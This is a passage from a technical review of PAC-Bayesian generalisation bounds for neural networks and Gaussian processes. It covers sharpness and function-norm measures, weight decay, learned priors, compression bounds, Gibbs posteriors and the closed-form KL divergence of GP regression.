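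| B | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

B and C are not comparable, which leaves five predictions. Four are right. The fifth is wrong because C has a larger generalisation gap than D despite being lower on both measures. The error rate is therefore 20 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for measures unrelated to the gap.

For each architecture, Cheng and colleagues trained about 50 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. The next table gives contradiction rates, in per cent, for the average version of sharpness in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. ResNet18 and VGG13 are convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and WideResNet is a wider residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size.

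| Networks compared | Weight norm, tiny noise | Weight norm, large noise | Function norm, tiny noise | Function norm, large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| ResNet18, no normalisation | 49.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13, no normalisation | 61.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| All four pooled | 65.6 | 29.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| WideResNet | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
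| WideResNet, no normalisation | 51.0 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 31.3 |

Within one architecture, the weight norm predicts generalisation well when the sharpness measure uses large noise. This fits the PAC-Bayesian bound, which contains the training error under noise of a definite size, not the curvature at a single point. Pooling the four CIFAR-10 architectures raises the rate for the weight norm to about 30 per cent, while the function norm stays at 2 per cent. Networks without normalisation seem to cause much of the increase. A pool of ResNet18, VGG13 and WideResNet, all with normalisation, gives 9.2 per cent for the weight norm even though it mixes two datasets. Adding their versions without normalisation raises this to 30.7 per cent.

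None of the sixteen pairs explained the WideResNet without normalisation. The best pair had a contradiction rate of 27.7 per cent, only slightly better than the 29.1 per cent for the function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether explaining this network requires better measurements or a third factor. The function norm was also less reliable with AdamW, a variant of Adam with separate weight decay. For ResNet18, its contradiction rate was 44.1 per cent with tiny noise and 3.6 per cent with large noise.

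These rates are not directly comparable with the scores of 0.360 and 0.398, though they look far better. The contradiction rate leaves out the pairs on which sharpness and complexity disagree, which are often the hard ones. If each measure independently misordered 20 per cent of pairs, the two would agree on 68 per cent of pairs and be wrong on only 5.9 per cent of those. Cheng and colleagues also omitted dropout from their sweeps, and in the earlier study both combined measures had negative coefficients when only dropout varied.

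### A norm on the outputs

Wilson's account of priors suggests why complexity may be better measured on a model's outputs than on its weights. A prior over weights matters through the functions it makes likely, and penalising every weight equally can favour poor functions. In his example, equal penalties on all the coefficients of a high-order polynomial correspond to a prior that is unlikely to generate realistic data. If the penalty instead grows with the order of the term, the same polynomial fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher-order terms only when the data require them. At every sample size he tried, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one.

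Cheng and colleagues compute the function norm on a fixed set of reference inputs. They subtract the mean from the network's class scores for each input, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 become 3, −1 and −2. The function norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the centred scores, which would be √14 if this were the only input. Any two weight vectors that give the same function have the same function norm.

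Its link with the KL term comes from the Gaussian formula, applied to outputs. A prior and posterior over weights give rise to distributions over the centred scores on the reference inputs. Suppose both are roughly Gaussian with the same variance σ_f² for every score, and the prior is centred at zero. The KL divergence between them is then

‖μ‖²/(2σ_f²),

where μ is the vector of average scores under the posterior. Replacing μ with the scores of the trained network gives the squared function norm, up to a constant. Cheng and colleagues call this a proxy and not an exact calculation. Its weakest assumption is probably the equal variance, because training usually leaves the outputs at familiar inputs much less variable than they were under the prior. In the exact formula, that difference adds a further term for every score.

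The function norm may also succeed partly because it measures overconfidence, which is a separate explanation from KL divergence. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap as test loss minus training loss, while Jiang and colleagues compare error rates. With cross-entropy, the loss on a wrong prediction grows with the size of the scores. In a two-class problem, a wrong prediction with a score difference of 2 has a loss of 2.13 nats, and doubling the scores raises the loss to 4.02 without adding any errors. The function norm also grows with the scores. A test on error rates would help to separate the two explanations.

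### Other explanations of weight decay

The weak link between weight norm and generalisation is less puzzling if weight decay helps for reasons other than a small final norm. One suggestion is that it helps by lowering the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions they use. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, the factors by which it stretches those directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that moderate weight decay preserves the largest singular values and removes the small ones, while too much makes the whole matrix collapse.

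D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained ResNet18 on small images with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same value for all runs. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, and only the large initial rates gave the best results. So neither the norm nor the penalised loss explains the difference in test error.

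Their explanation relies on the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which comes from estimating the gradient from a few examples at a time. This noise fades as the cross-entropy approaches zero. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps both the loss and the noise above zero. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the noise acts as a penalty on the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In support, they found that settings with the same product of learning rate and weight decay gave similar test errors, with the best product near 0.005 on one dataset. The conjecture is unproven. If it is right, weight decay still helps a PAC-Bayesian bound, but through the network's sensitivity to its weights. A less sensitive network tolerates more weight noise, and the larger σ lowers the KL term for the same distance.

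Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, also found that weight decay affects sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Under plain gradient descent, sharpness usually rises during training until it hovers around 2 divided by the learning rate, or 100 for a rate of 0.02. Weight decay slowed this rise. In a fully connected network with a weight decay of 0.02, sharpness settled near 80, far below the 99.98 that a simple calculation predicts. In convolutional networks, weight decay mainly damped the oscillations around the limit. The experiments used 5,000 training images and show that weight decay changes the course of training. Stronger weight decay did not harm the test loss, but that is not evidence of better generalisation.

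The case against weight decay acting as a regulariser is stronger for language models, because they have almost no generalisation gap to close. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in roughly one pass over its text, and the gap was near zero even without weight decay. Weight decay still lowered the training loss. With Adam, the size of an update depends little on the size of the weights, so smaller weights change direction faster, as they would under a higher learning rate. In 32-bit arithmetic, a run without weight decay reproduced the whole loss curve when its learning rate was adjusted to match this effect. In a 16-bit format common in large-scale training, runs without weight decay diverged at a learning rate of 0.001, while runs with it remained stable. D'Angelo and colleagues call weight decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in their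 abstract but write "seldom" in their conclusion, and "seldom" better suits experiments on networks of this size.

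## How large the KL term is in practice and how the prior shrinks it

If Q makes no mistakes on the training data, the binary-kl form guarantees an error rate of at most 9.5 per cent when the KL divergence is 0.1 nats per training example, 50 per cent when it is 0.69 and 86 per cent when it is 2. With two equally common classes, random guessing has a 50 per cent error rate, so the bound is useless once the KL divergence exceeds about 0.7 nats per training example.

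If the prior is chosen without regard to the solution, the KL divergence easily exceeds that limit. For a network with 471,000 weights and 55,000 training examples, if the posterior noise on each weight has half the prior's standard deviation, the width term of the Gaussian formula alone is 150,000 nats, or 2.7 nats per example, even if training has not moved the weights.

John Langford and Rich Caruana kept the KL term small in 2001, but only for networks with two hidden units and several hundred training examples. They changed one weight at a time to find how far it could move before the training error rose by about 1 per cent, and used that distance to set the weight's noise. The method fails for large networks, where most single weights hardly affect the predictions, so testing them separately doesn't show how much noise can be added to all of them at once.

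### The 2017 calculation on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* used gradient descent to find the noise for all weights at once. The procedure had six steps:

1. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem (digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9), drew random initial weights w₀ and trained the network in the ordinary way for 20 passes over 55,000 images.
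2. They centred Q at the trained weights, with a separate noise variance for each weight. The prior was a Gaussian centred at w₀ with a single variance σ².
3. They ran 200,000 more steps of gradient descent on the square-root bound, drawing fresh noise at each step and adjusting the centre of Q, its variances and σ². A smooth loss stood in for the error rate, which has no useful gradient.
4. They rounded σ² to a grid of values 0.1 × exp(−j/100) and split the failure probability over this infinite list. The starting value, exp(−6), corresponds to j = 370 and adds about 12 nats.
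5. They drew 150,000 networks from Q to estimate its training error, because nobody can compute the average over all weight vectors. A binomial bound on the sampling error, with its own failure probability of 0.01, raised the estimate by at most 0.002.
6. They inverted the binary kl to get a bound that holds with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | KL (nats) | Training error with noise | Test error with noise | Bound |
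|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Two of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | vacuous |

Using five times as many weights raised the KL divergence by only two-thirds, while training on random labels raised it 39-fold, to 3.7 nats per image. The bound can therefore be used to distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorised noise. However, the 16 per cent bound is about five times the error rate on test images, and it applies to the noisy network from step 3. For true labels, the original trained weights stayed well within the spread of Q.

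Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained networks with objectives that stay closer to the binary-kl form when errors are rare. With a prior centred at the random initial weights, a convolutional network classifying all ten digits had an error bound of 21.7 per cent and a KL divergence of 0.104 nats per image. The noisy network's test error was 5.1 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for ordinary training. The KL term dominated the objective, so the posterior stayed too close to a prior that contained no information about digits.

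### Learning the prior on part of the data

Since a prior learned from separate data is valid, an analyst can train it on m of the n examples and compute the bound on the rest. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) credits Seeger as probably the first to do this. In the form that *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives, the binary-kl bound becomes

kl( r′(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ) / (n − m),

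where r′(Q) is the empirical risk on the n − m examples that the prior has not seen. The posterior may still use all n.

Training the prior on part of the data leaves fewer examples in the bound's denominator. If the prior uses half the data, the KL divergence must fall by more than half for the split to tighten the bound, and if it uses 90 per cent, by more than 90 per cent. In the running example, with 60,000 examples, a training error of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, the bound was 0.134. If a prior trained on 30,000 of those examples cuts the KL divergence to 500 nats, the bound falls to 0.057.

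Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues cut the convolutional network's KL divergence from 0.104 to 0.0001 nats per example by learning the prior's centre on part of MNIST. The bound on the noisy network's error fell from 21.7 to 1.55 per cent, and the network's test error was 1.04 per cent.

In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in a fully connected network with 838,000 weights. A prior centred at the initial weights gave a test error of 11.6 per cent and a bound of 30.3 per cent. Training the prior on 70 per cent of the data reduced the error to 2.2 per cent and the bound to 3.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, their best bound was about 23 per cent, for a noisy network with an error of about 20 per cent, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave an error of 16 per cent.

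A plain split leaves the first m examples out of the final risk estimate. Yi-Shan Wu and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with recursive PAC-Bayes, which *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) applies to reinforcement learning. They divide the data into several parts and use each part's posterior as the prior for the next. At stage t they write the risk as

R(Q_t) = [ R(Q_t) − κR(Q_{t−1}) ] + κR(Q_{t−1}),

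where κ is a fraction such as one half. The second term already has a bound from the previous stage. The bracket needs a new PAC-Bayes bound, but it concerns only how much worse the new posterior is than a fraction of the old one. All the data then contribute to the certificate, at the cost of one more bound at every stage.

### Priors that depend on the data distribution

A prior may also depend on the unknown source of the data, since the source is fixed before anyone draws the sample. For a given learning rule that turns a sample S into Q(S), let P* be the average of Q(S) over all possible samples. Then for any prior P,

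average of KL(Q(S)‖P) = average of KL(Q(S)‖P*) + KL(P*‖P).

The last term is never negative, so P* gives the smallest KL divergence on average. Dziugaite and colleagues call P* the oracle prior. The first term on the right is the mutual information between the sample and the learned weights. No choice of prior can reduce this term if one evaluates the bound on the whole sample.

Even the oracle prior can give a vacuous bound. In one example, a linear classifier is trained in one pass over 100 noisy examples. The t-th example changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1/t, so most of the noise in the final weights comes from the early examples. The oracle prior can't account for that noise, so the bound exceeds 1. A prior trained on the first 24 examples accounts for 98 per cent of the noise variance, and the bound computed on the other 76 is about 0.15.

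Nobody knows P* for a real network. Dziugaite and colleagues approximated it by training on extra data that the posterior never used, which they call a ghost sample. They compared this approximation with a prior trained only on the first part of the posterior's own training data, in the same order. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, the ghost sample no longer gave an advantage once the prior was trained on 40 per cent of the training data.

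Another approach, which Catoni developed and Guy Lever and colleagues extended, needs no estimate of the oracle prior. Take a base distribution fixed in advance, and let P be that distribution reweighted by exp(−λR(h)), with the true risk in the exponent. Let Q be the Gibbs posterior, which has r(h) in place of R(h). Nobody can compute P, but writing out the two log ratios gives

KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) = λ × [ (generalisation gap of Q) − (generalisation gap of P) ].

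The PAC-Bayes bound itself limits Q's generalisation gap to about √(KL(Q‖P)/2n). If we ignore the smaller terms, KL(Q‖P) is then at most about λ²/(2n), and the bound on the gap is about λ/(2n).

This result doesn't depend on the labels, so when λ is large it can't be small for a network that also fits random labels. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list MNIST figures that Dziugaite and Roy computed in 2018. At λ = 3,000, the noisy network had a test error of 12 per cent and the bound of Lever and colleagues was 26 per cent. At λ = 100,000, the test error fell to 6 per cent and the bound rose to 100 per cent.

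### Priors that favour compressible models

A prior can also stay fixed and favour models with short descriptions. The KL term is then about L ln 2 nats for a description of L bits, plus a small term for encoding L. A LeNet-5 network with 431,000 weights stored in 32 bits each would have a KL term of 9.6 million nats, or 159 nats per MNIST training image. A one-kilobyte description gives a KL term of 5,700 nats, close to that of Dziugaite and Roy's smaller network.

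Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) compressed trained networks by removing weights and storing the rest at low precision. Their bound on the error rate of LeNet-5 on MNIST was 46 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for the data-dependent priors of Dziugaite and colleagues. For ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, their bound was 96.5 per cent, just below the 99.9 per cent error rate of random guessing. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues lowered this to 93.5 per cent in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained networks only along a limited number of random directions in weight space, so a short list of coordinates describes each trained network.

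Bounds for language models, like those for classifiers, need a limit on the log loss. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes how Lotfi and colleagues set one in 2024 by smoothing the predicted probabilities. For example, mixing in a 10 per cent share of uniform guessing over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens limits the loss to 18.9 bits. Lotfi and colleagues also restricted training to low-rank changes of the weight matrices, and searched for those changes along random directions. Their bound for a small GPT-2 model was about 12 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. This shows that the model has learned regularities that extend beyond its training text, but the bound is far above the loss of a normally trained model.

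These guarantees cover only the compressed model, which usually predicts less well than the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend them to the original with a second, unlabelled dataset. Wherever two classifiers give the same label, they are right or wrong together, so

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that the two disagree.

Suppose the compressed surrogate has a certified error rate of at most 10 per cent and disagrees with the original on 200 of 10,000 new inputs. A binomial bound puts the disagreement rate at no more than 2.4 per cent, so the original errs on at most 12.4 per cent of inputs. If each bound has a failure probability of 0.05, both hold with probability at least 0.9. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to a GPT-2 and a DistilBERT model that classify Amazon reviews, without changing the original models' training.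 Estimating the disagreement term requires labels for some losses, but not for error rates.

### Sampling the best posterior

A loose bound may come from a poor prior or from a poor posterior. Nearly all calculations with noisy networks use a Gaussian Q with independent noise on each weight, and the best Q may be quite different. The Gibbs posterior with λ = n minimises the bound by Thiemann and colleagues at γ = 1. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, drew samples from this posterior to find out how much the Gaussian restriction loosens the bound.

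The difficulty is the KL divergence, which contains the constant G. The derivative of −ln G with respect to λ is r(Q_λ), the training loss of the Gibbs posterior, and −ln G is 0 at λ = 0. Therefore

KL(Q_λ‖P) = ∫₀^λ r(Q_t) dt − λ r(Q_λ).

On a plot of the training loss against t, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. Computing it this way is called thermodynamic integration. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, at λ = 200, the area under the curve is 22.30 and the area under the line, λ r(Q_λ), is 20.00, so the KL divergence is 2.30 nats, as in the table.

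Ujváry and colleagues therefore sampled at a series of values of t from 0 to n and estimated the loss at each. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves a weight vector through the loss landscape like a ball with random pushes, and ran four chains of 5,000 samples at each value. They added up the area with the trapezium rule, which errs on the safe side wherever the curve is convex. Small fully connected networks and a Gaussian prior independent of the data gave these results:

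| Data | Posterior | KL per example (nats) | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | Gaussian | 0.0105 | 0.093 | 0.164 |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | Gibbs | 0.0195 | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| MNIST, ten digits | Gaussian | 0.0196 | 0.120 | 0.207 |
| MNIST, ten digits | Gibbs | 0.0334 | 0.069 | 0.176 |

The Gibbs posterior's KL divergence was almost twice as large as the Gaussian posterior's, but its training error was so much lower that its bound was 3 to 6 percentage points tighter. The Gaussian family can't follow the shape of the region of good weights, so it either includes bad weight vectors or becomes too narrow. Even with the Gibbs posterior, the bound for ten digits was 2.5 times the test error. The Gaussian approximation is therefore only part of the reason bounds with fixed priors are loose. Ujváry (2023), in *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational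 Approximations*, found that the Gaussian bounds came closer to the Gibbs estimates as networks became deeper.

These figures are estimates, not strict certificates, because successive samples from a chain are correlated and no diagnostic can prove that a chain has reached its target distribution. Ujváry and colleagues computed the bounds under three sets of assumptions, and even under the most cautious set, the Gibbs posterior gave a tighter bound than the Gaussian.

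Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, used the same area to explain how networks that can fit random labels generalise on real ones. Earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior were of order λ/n or its square root, so they were vacuous for λ > n. Maurer and colleagues instead compute the area A from the training losses at smaller values of λ. For a hypothesis with zero training error, drawn from the Gibbs posterior, their bound is

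R(h) ≤ 2( A + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

In their example, a network with 400,000 weights trained on 2,000 MNIST images reaches a low training error on both true and random labels if λ is large enough. With true labels, the training error falls even at small λ, so the area is small. An area of 100 nats would give a bound of 10.7 per cent at δ = 0.05. With random two-class labels, any fixed hypothesis fits all 2,000 labels with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so a posterior that fits them perfectly has a KL divergence of at least 1,386 nats on average, which makes the bound vacuous.

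Practical samplers only approximate the Gibbs posterior, and the known guarantees on their accuracy are too weak for a rigorous bound on real problems. Maurer and colleagues therefore rescale the area using a second run on random labels, where the true error is one half. The results were close to the test errors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the rescaling is a heuristic that the theorem doesn't cover.

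### A plain test set as the rival

Anyone who wants only a guarantee can hold out some data and count mistakes. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) distinguishes such test-set bounds from train-set bounds, which use the same sample to choose the predictor and evaluate the bound. With 100 mistakes on 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate is at most 1.26 per cent. The calculation needs no prior or noise in the weights, and it applies to the network that people will use. However, the 10,000 held-out examples can't be used for training, and comparing M candidate networks on the same test set adds ln M to the confidence term.

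Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, argue that learned priors turn PAC-Bayes into a complicated version of a test-set bound. For the MNIST network with a PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55 per cent, they stop after training the prior and use the remaining data as a test set, which gives a bound of 1.20 per cent. The second stage of training had hardly changed the network, whose central weights had a test error of 1.04 per cent before it and 1.05 per cent after.

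For most PAC-Bayes bounds, including those with fixed priors, the best value over all posteriors depends only on how the prior distributes its probability over levels of empirical risk. In Catoni's 2003 bound, for example, the minimum is −(ln G)/λ, where G is the prior average of exp(−λr(h)). A good bound therefore requires a prior that already gives enough probability to good predictors. With 60,000 examples and no training mistakes, a binary-kl bound of 5 per cent allows a KL divergence of at most 3,068 nats. If Q is the prior restricted to predictors that make no training mistakes, the prior must have given them a total probability of at least exp(−3,068). The theorem doesn't explain why a prior would give them that much probability. If the prior comes from training on half the data, an explanation must first cover why that training worked.

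Dziugaite and colleagues reply that a held-out test can show that a network generalises but not why. Their posterior depends on the whole sample, so a small KL divergence shows that the learning algorithm is stable, in the sense that its final weights are predictable from an early part of the data. They found that the bound weakens when training continues to a lower training error, because the extra steps move the weights less predictably. This only partly answers the objection, because stability explains why the rest of the data changed the weights little but not why the first part was enough to learn the task.

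Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue that the bounds are useful in practice. Over more than 600 training runs with different settings, the bound rose and fell with the test error, so one can use it to choose settings without a separate validation set. PAC-Bayes can also improve greatly on the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues themselves give an example with two predictors, one that makes no mistakes on 500 examples and one that is wrong on half of them. The uniform prior has an average error of 25 per cent, while the Gibbs posterior has a bound of 6.2 per cent.

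The objection about learned priors does not apply to compression bounds with a prior fixed before training, because these use every example both to train the model and to compute the bound. However, they are also the loosest. On MNIST, fixed priors gave an error bound of 46 per cent in 2019, and learned priors gave 1.55 per cent a year later. A test-set bound is slightly tighter than the learned-prior bound.

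## The KL divergence of Gaussian process regression

So far, Q and P have been distributions over a list of hypotheses or over the weights of a model. In Gaussian process regression, where the labels are real numbers, they are distributions over functions. The KL divergence between them is finite even though a function has infinitely many values, and it has an exact formula, which again contains a squared norm.

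### Gaussian processes and their regression posterior

A Gaussian process (GP) is a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its distribution depends only on a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel k, where k(x, x′) is the covariance of f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = c exp( −‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²) ),

where c is the prior variance at each input and ℓ is the length scale. Function values one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and three length scales apart, 0.01. A prior with a long length scale therefore favours functions that vary slowly.

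GP regression assumes that each training label is the function value at that input plus independent Gaussian noise of variance v. Let K be the n by n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k(x) the column of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, y the column of labels and I the identity matrix. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is again a GP, with

mean at x = k(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y,

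variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k(x).

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. The posterior variance is small near training inputs and returns to its prior value far from them.

A PAC-Bayesian bound does not require the noise assumption to be true. *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (Reeb, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) uses these formulas only as a convenient family of posteriors and treats v as adjustable.

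### Why the weights have no finite norm

Sejdinovic (2019), in *SC4/SM8 Advanced Topics in Statistical Machine Learning*, defines a parametric model as one with a fixed, finite number of parameters, however large the dataset. Those parameters summarise the data, so we can discard the training set after fitting. GP regression is non-parametric. Its posterior mean needs one coefficient for each training example, so the number of coefficients grows with the dataset.

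One can write a GP as a weighted sum of fixed features, f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, with an independent standard normal prior on each weight. For the squared exponential kernel, this sum has infinitely many terms. The squared norm of d random weights from this prior is about d, so with infinitely many weights it is infinite for almost every function drawn from the prior or the posterior.

The KL divergence is finite even though the Gaussian formula for weights has a width term for each of infinitely many weights. The n training examples can change the distribution in at most n directions of the weight space. Q and P agree in all the other directions, so those add nothing to the KL divergence.

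### Why only the training inputs count

The same conclusion follows without any weights. Write f_X for the values of the function at the training inputs and "rest" for its values everywhere else. The logarithm of Q/P splits into a part for f_X and a part for the rest given f_X. Averaging under Q gives the chain rule, which *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) also uses for this purpose:

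KL(Q‖P) = KL( Q(f_X) ‖ P(f_X) ) + average of KL( Q(rest | f_X) ‖ P(rest | f_X) ).

The last term is zero because the posterior and the prior have the same conditional distribution given f_X. The labels are noisy copies of the values in f_X, so once f_X is known they add no information about the function elsewhere. Reeb and colleagues confirm this by direct calculation, in which both the labels and v drop out of the conditional distribution. This leaves a KL divergence between two n-dimensional Gaussians.

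Seeger proved a more general version in 2002. He starts with any Gaussian distribution over f_X, extends it to all other inputs with the prior's conditional distribution, and shows that the density ratio between the two processes equals the ratio at the training inputs. The result therefore doesn't depend on Bayes' rule or Gaussian noise, but it does require Q and P to have the same conditional distribution, which they generally don't if their kernels differ.

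For a single training input with kernel value 1, label 1 and v = 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.16 nats. At a second input one length scale away, the posterior has mean 0.55 and variance 0.67, while the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The KL divergence at the second input alone is 0.19 nats, but the KL divergence for the two inputs together is still 1.16 nats. This is because, given the function value at the first input, Q and the prior have the same distribution for the value at the second.

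### The closed form

Applying the standard formula for two Gaussians gives

KL(Q‖P) = ½ ln det(I + K/v) − ½ tr[ K(K + vI)⁻¹ ] + ½ yᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹K(K + vI)⁻¹y,

where det is the determinant and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula is easier to read in terms of the eigenvalues a₁, …, aₙ of K. Each eigenvalue is the prior variance of the function along one pattern of values across the training inputs. If zᵢ is the component of the labels along the i-th pattern, then

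KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ [ ln(1 + aᵢ/v) − aᵢ/(aᵢ + v) + aᵢzᵢ²/(aᵢ + v)² ].

The logarithms add up to the information gain, which is the mutual information between the labels and the function if the model is correct. They do not depend on the observed label values. A pattern contributes a lot if its prior variance is large compared with the noise, because the data then narrow the distribution sharply in that direction.

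The ratios aᵢ/(aᵢ + v) add up to the effective dimension, the number of patterns that the data determine, with partly determined patterns counted as fractions. Flynn (2025), in *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression*, notes that the effective dimension measures how sensitive the information gain is to the noise level. The KL formula subtracts half the effective dimension from the information gain, and the difference is never negative.

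The quadratic term is half the squared norm of the posterior mean's weights, so it matches the formula ‖w‖²/(2σ²) with σ = 1. This norm is finite, whereas the weights of a random function have an infinite norm. The posterior mean is also the solution of kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus v times the same squared norm.

This norm is large for functions that change quickly between inputs where the prior function values are strongly correlated. Suppose two training inputs have a kernel value of 0.99 between them and v = 0.001. The quadratic term is 0.5 nats if both labels are 1, and 83 nats if one label is 1 and the other is −1.

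When the labels are drawn from the model, the trace term and the quadratic term cancel on average, so the average KL divergence equals the information gain. A quadratic term much larger than half the effective dimension is a sign that the prior doesn't suit the data.

### One training point and vanishing noise

With one training point, kernel value 1 and label 1, the formula becomes

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ ln(1 + 1/v) − 1/(1 + v) + 1/(1 + v)² ].

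| Noise variance v | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Log-determinant term | Trace term | Quadratic term | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 1.20 | −0.45 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 3.45 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 3.45 |
| 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 6.91 |

As v shrinks, the squared norm approaches 1 and only the log-determinant term keeps growing, by 1.15 nats for every tenfold cut in v. A norm penalty alone would leave out this growth. At v = 0, the posterior fixes the function value at the training input exactly, so the KL divergence is infinite, as it is for a point mass on a single weight vector.

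With n distinct training inputs, once v is far below the smallest eigenvalue of K, each tenfold cut in v adds about 1.15 nats per example to the KL divergence. A bound for two equally common classes is useless once the KL divergence exceeds about 0.7 nats per example, so a GP that reproduces its training labels almost exactly by making v this small can't have a useful bound.

### The price of choosing a kernel

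The noise variance v appears only in the posterior, so a learner can tune it on the training data without correction. The kernel settings c and ℓ belong to the prior, so they have to come from a grid fixed in advance, like the prior variance for a neural network. Reeb and colleagues first optimise these settings as continuous numbers, then round the logarithm of each to two decimal places between −6 and 6. Each setting therefore has 1,201 candidate values and adds ln 1,201 ≈ 7.1 nats to the KL term.

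A kernel with one variance and one length scale adds 14.2 nats. A kernel with a separate length scale for each input feature can learn which features matter, but with 13 features it has 14 settings and adds 99 nats. With 404 training examples, that is 0.25 nats per example, enough on its own to raise a bound from 0 to 22 per cent. With 12,000 examples and 27 settings, the addition is 0.016 nats per example. In a test on artificial data, rounding more coarsely, to as few as one decimal place, didn't change the predictions much.

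### Cubic cost and inducing points

Computing the KL divergence exactly requires factorising an n by n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². For 32,000 examples, the matrix has about a billion entries and takes about 8 gigabytes in double precision. An optimiser that tunes the kernel has to factorise a new matrix at every step.

Sparse GPs avoid this by summarising the function with its values at M inducing points, where M is much smaller than n. The learner chooses a Gaussian distribution over those M values, with mean u and covariance B, and extends it to all other inputs with the prior's conditional distribution. This is the construction in Seeger's proof with inducing points in place of training inputs, so the KL divergence again reduces to one between finite Gaussians:

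KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ uᵀK_M⁻¹u + tr(K_M⁻¹B) − M − ln det(K_M⁻¹B) ],

where K_M is the kernel matrix of the inducing points. A training step then takes time proportional to nM² + M³. With 32,000 examples and 500 inducing points, this is roughly 4,000 times fewer operations. The locations of the inducing points belong to Q, so the learner can move them freely at no extra cost in the bound.

The guarantee covers the sparse GP itself, so using it doesn't require knowing how closely the sparse GP approximates the full posterior. The approximation can still make the predictions worse. In a test on a three-tank process, *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports that a full GP took 66.5 seconds and a sparse GP with ten inducing points took 0.028 seconds. But the typical error was 1.24 for the sparse GP, compared with 0.90 for the full GP, and the sparse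 GP's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only 82 per cent of the true values.

### Seeger's bounds on handwritten digits

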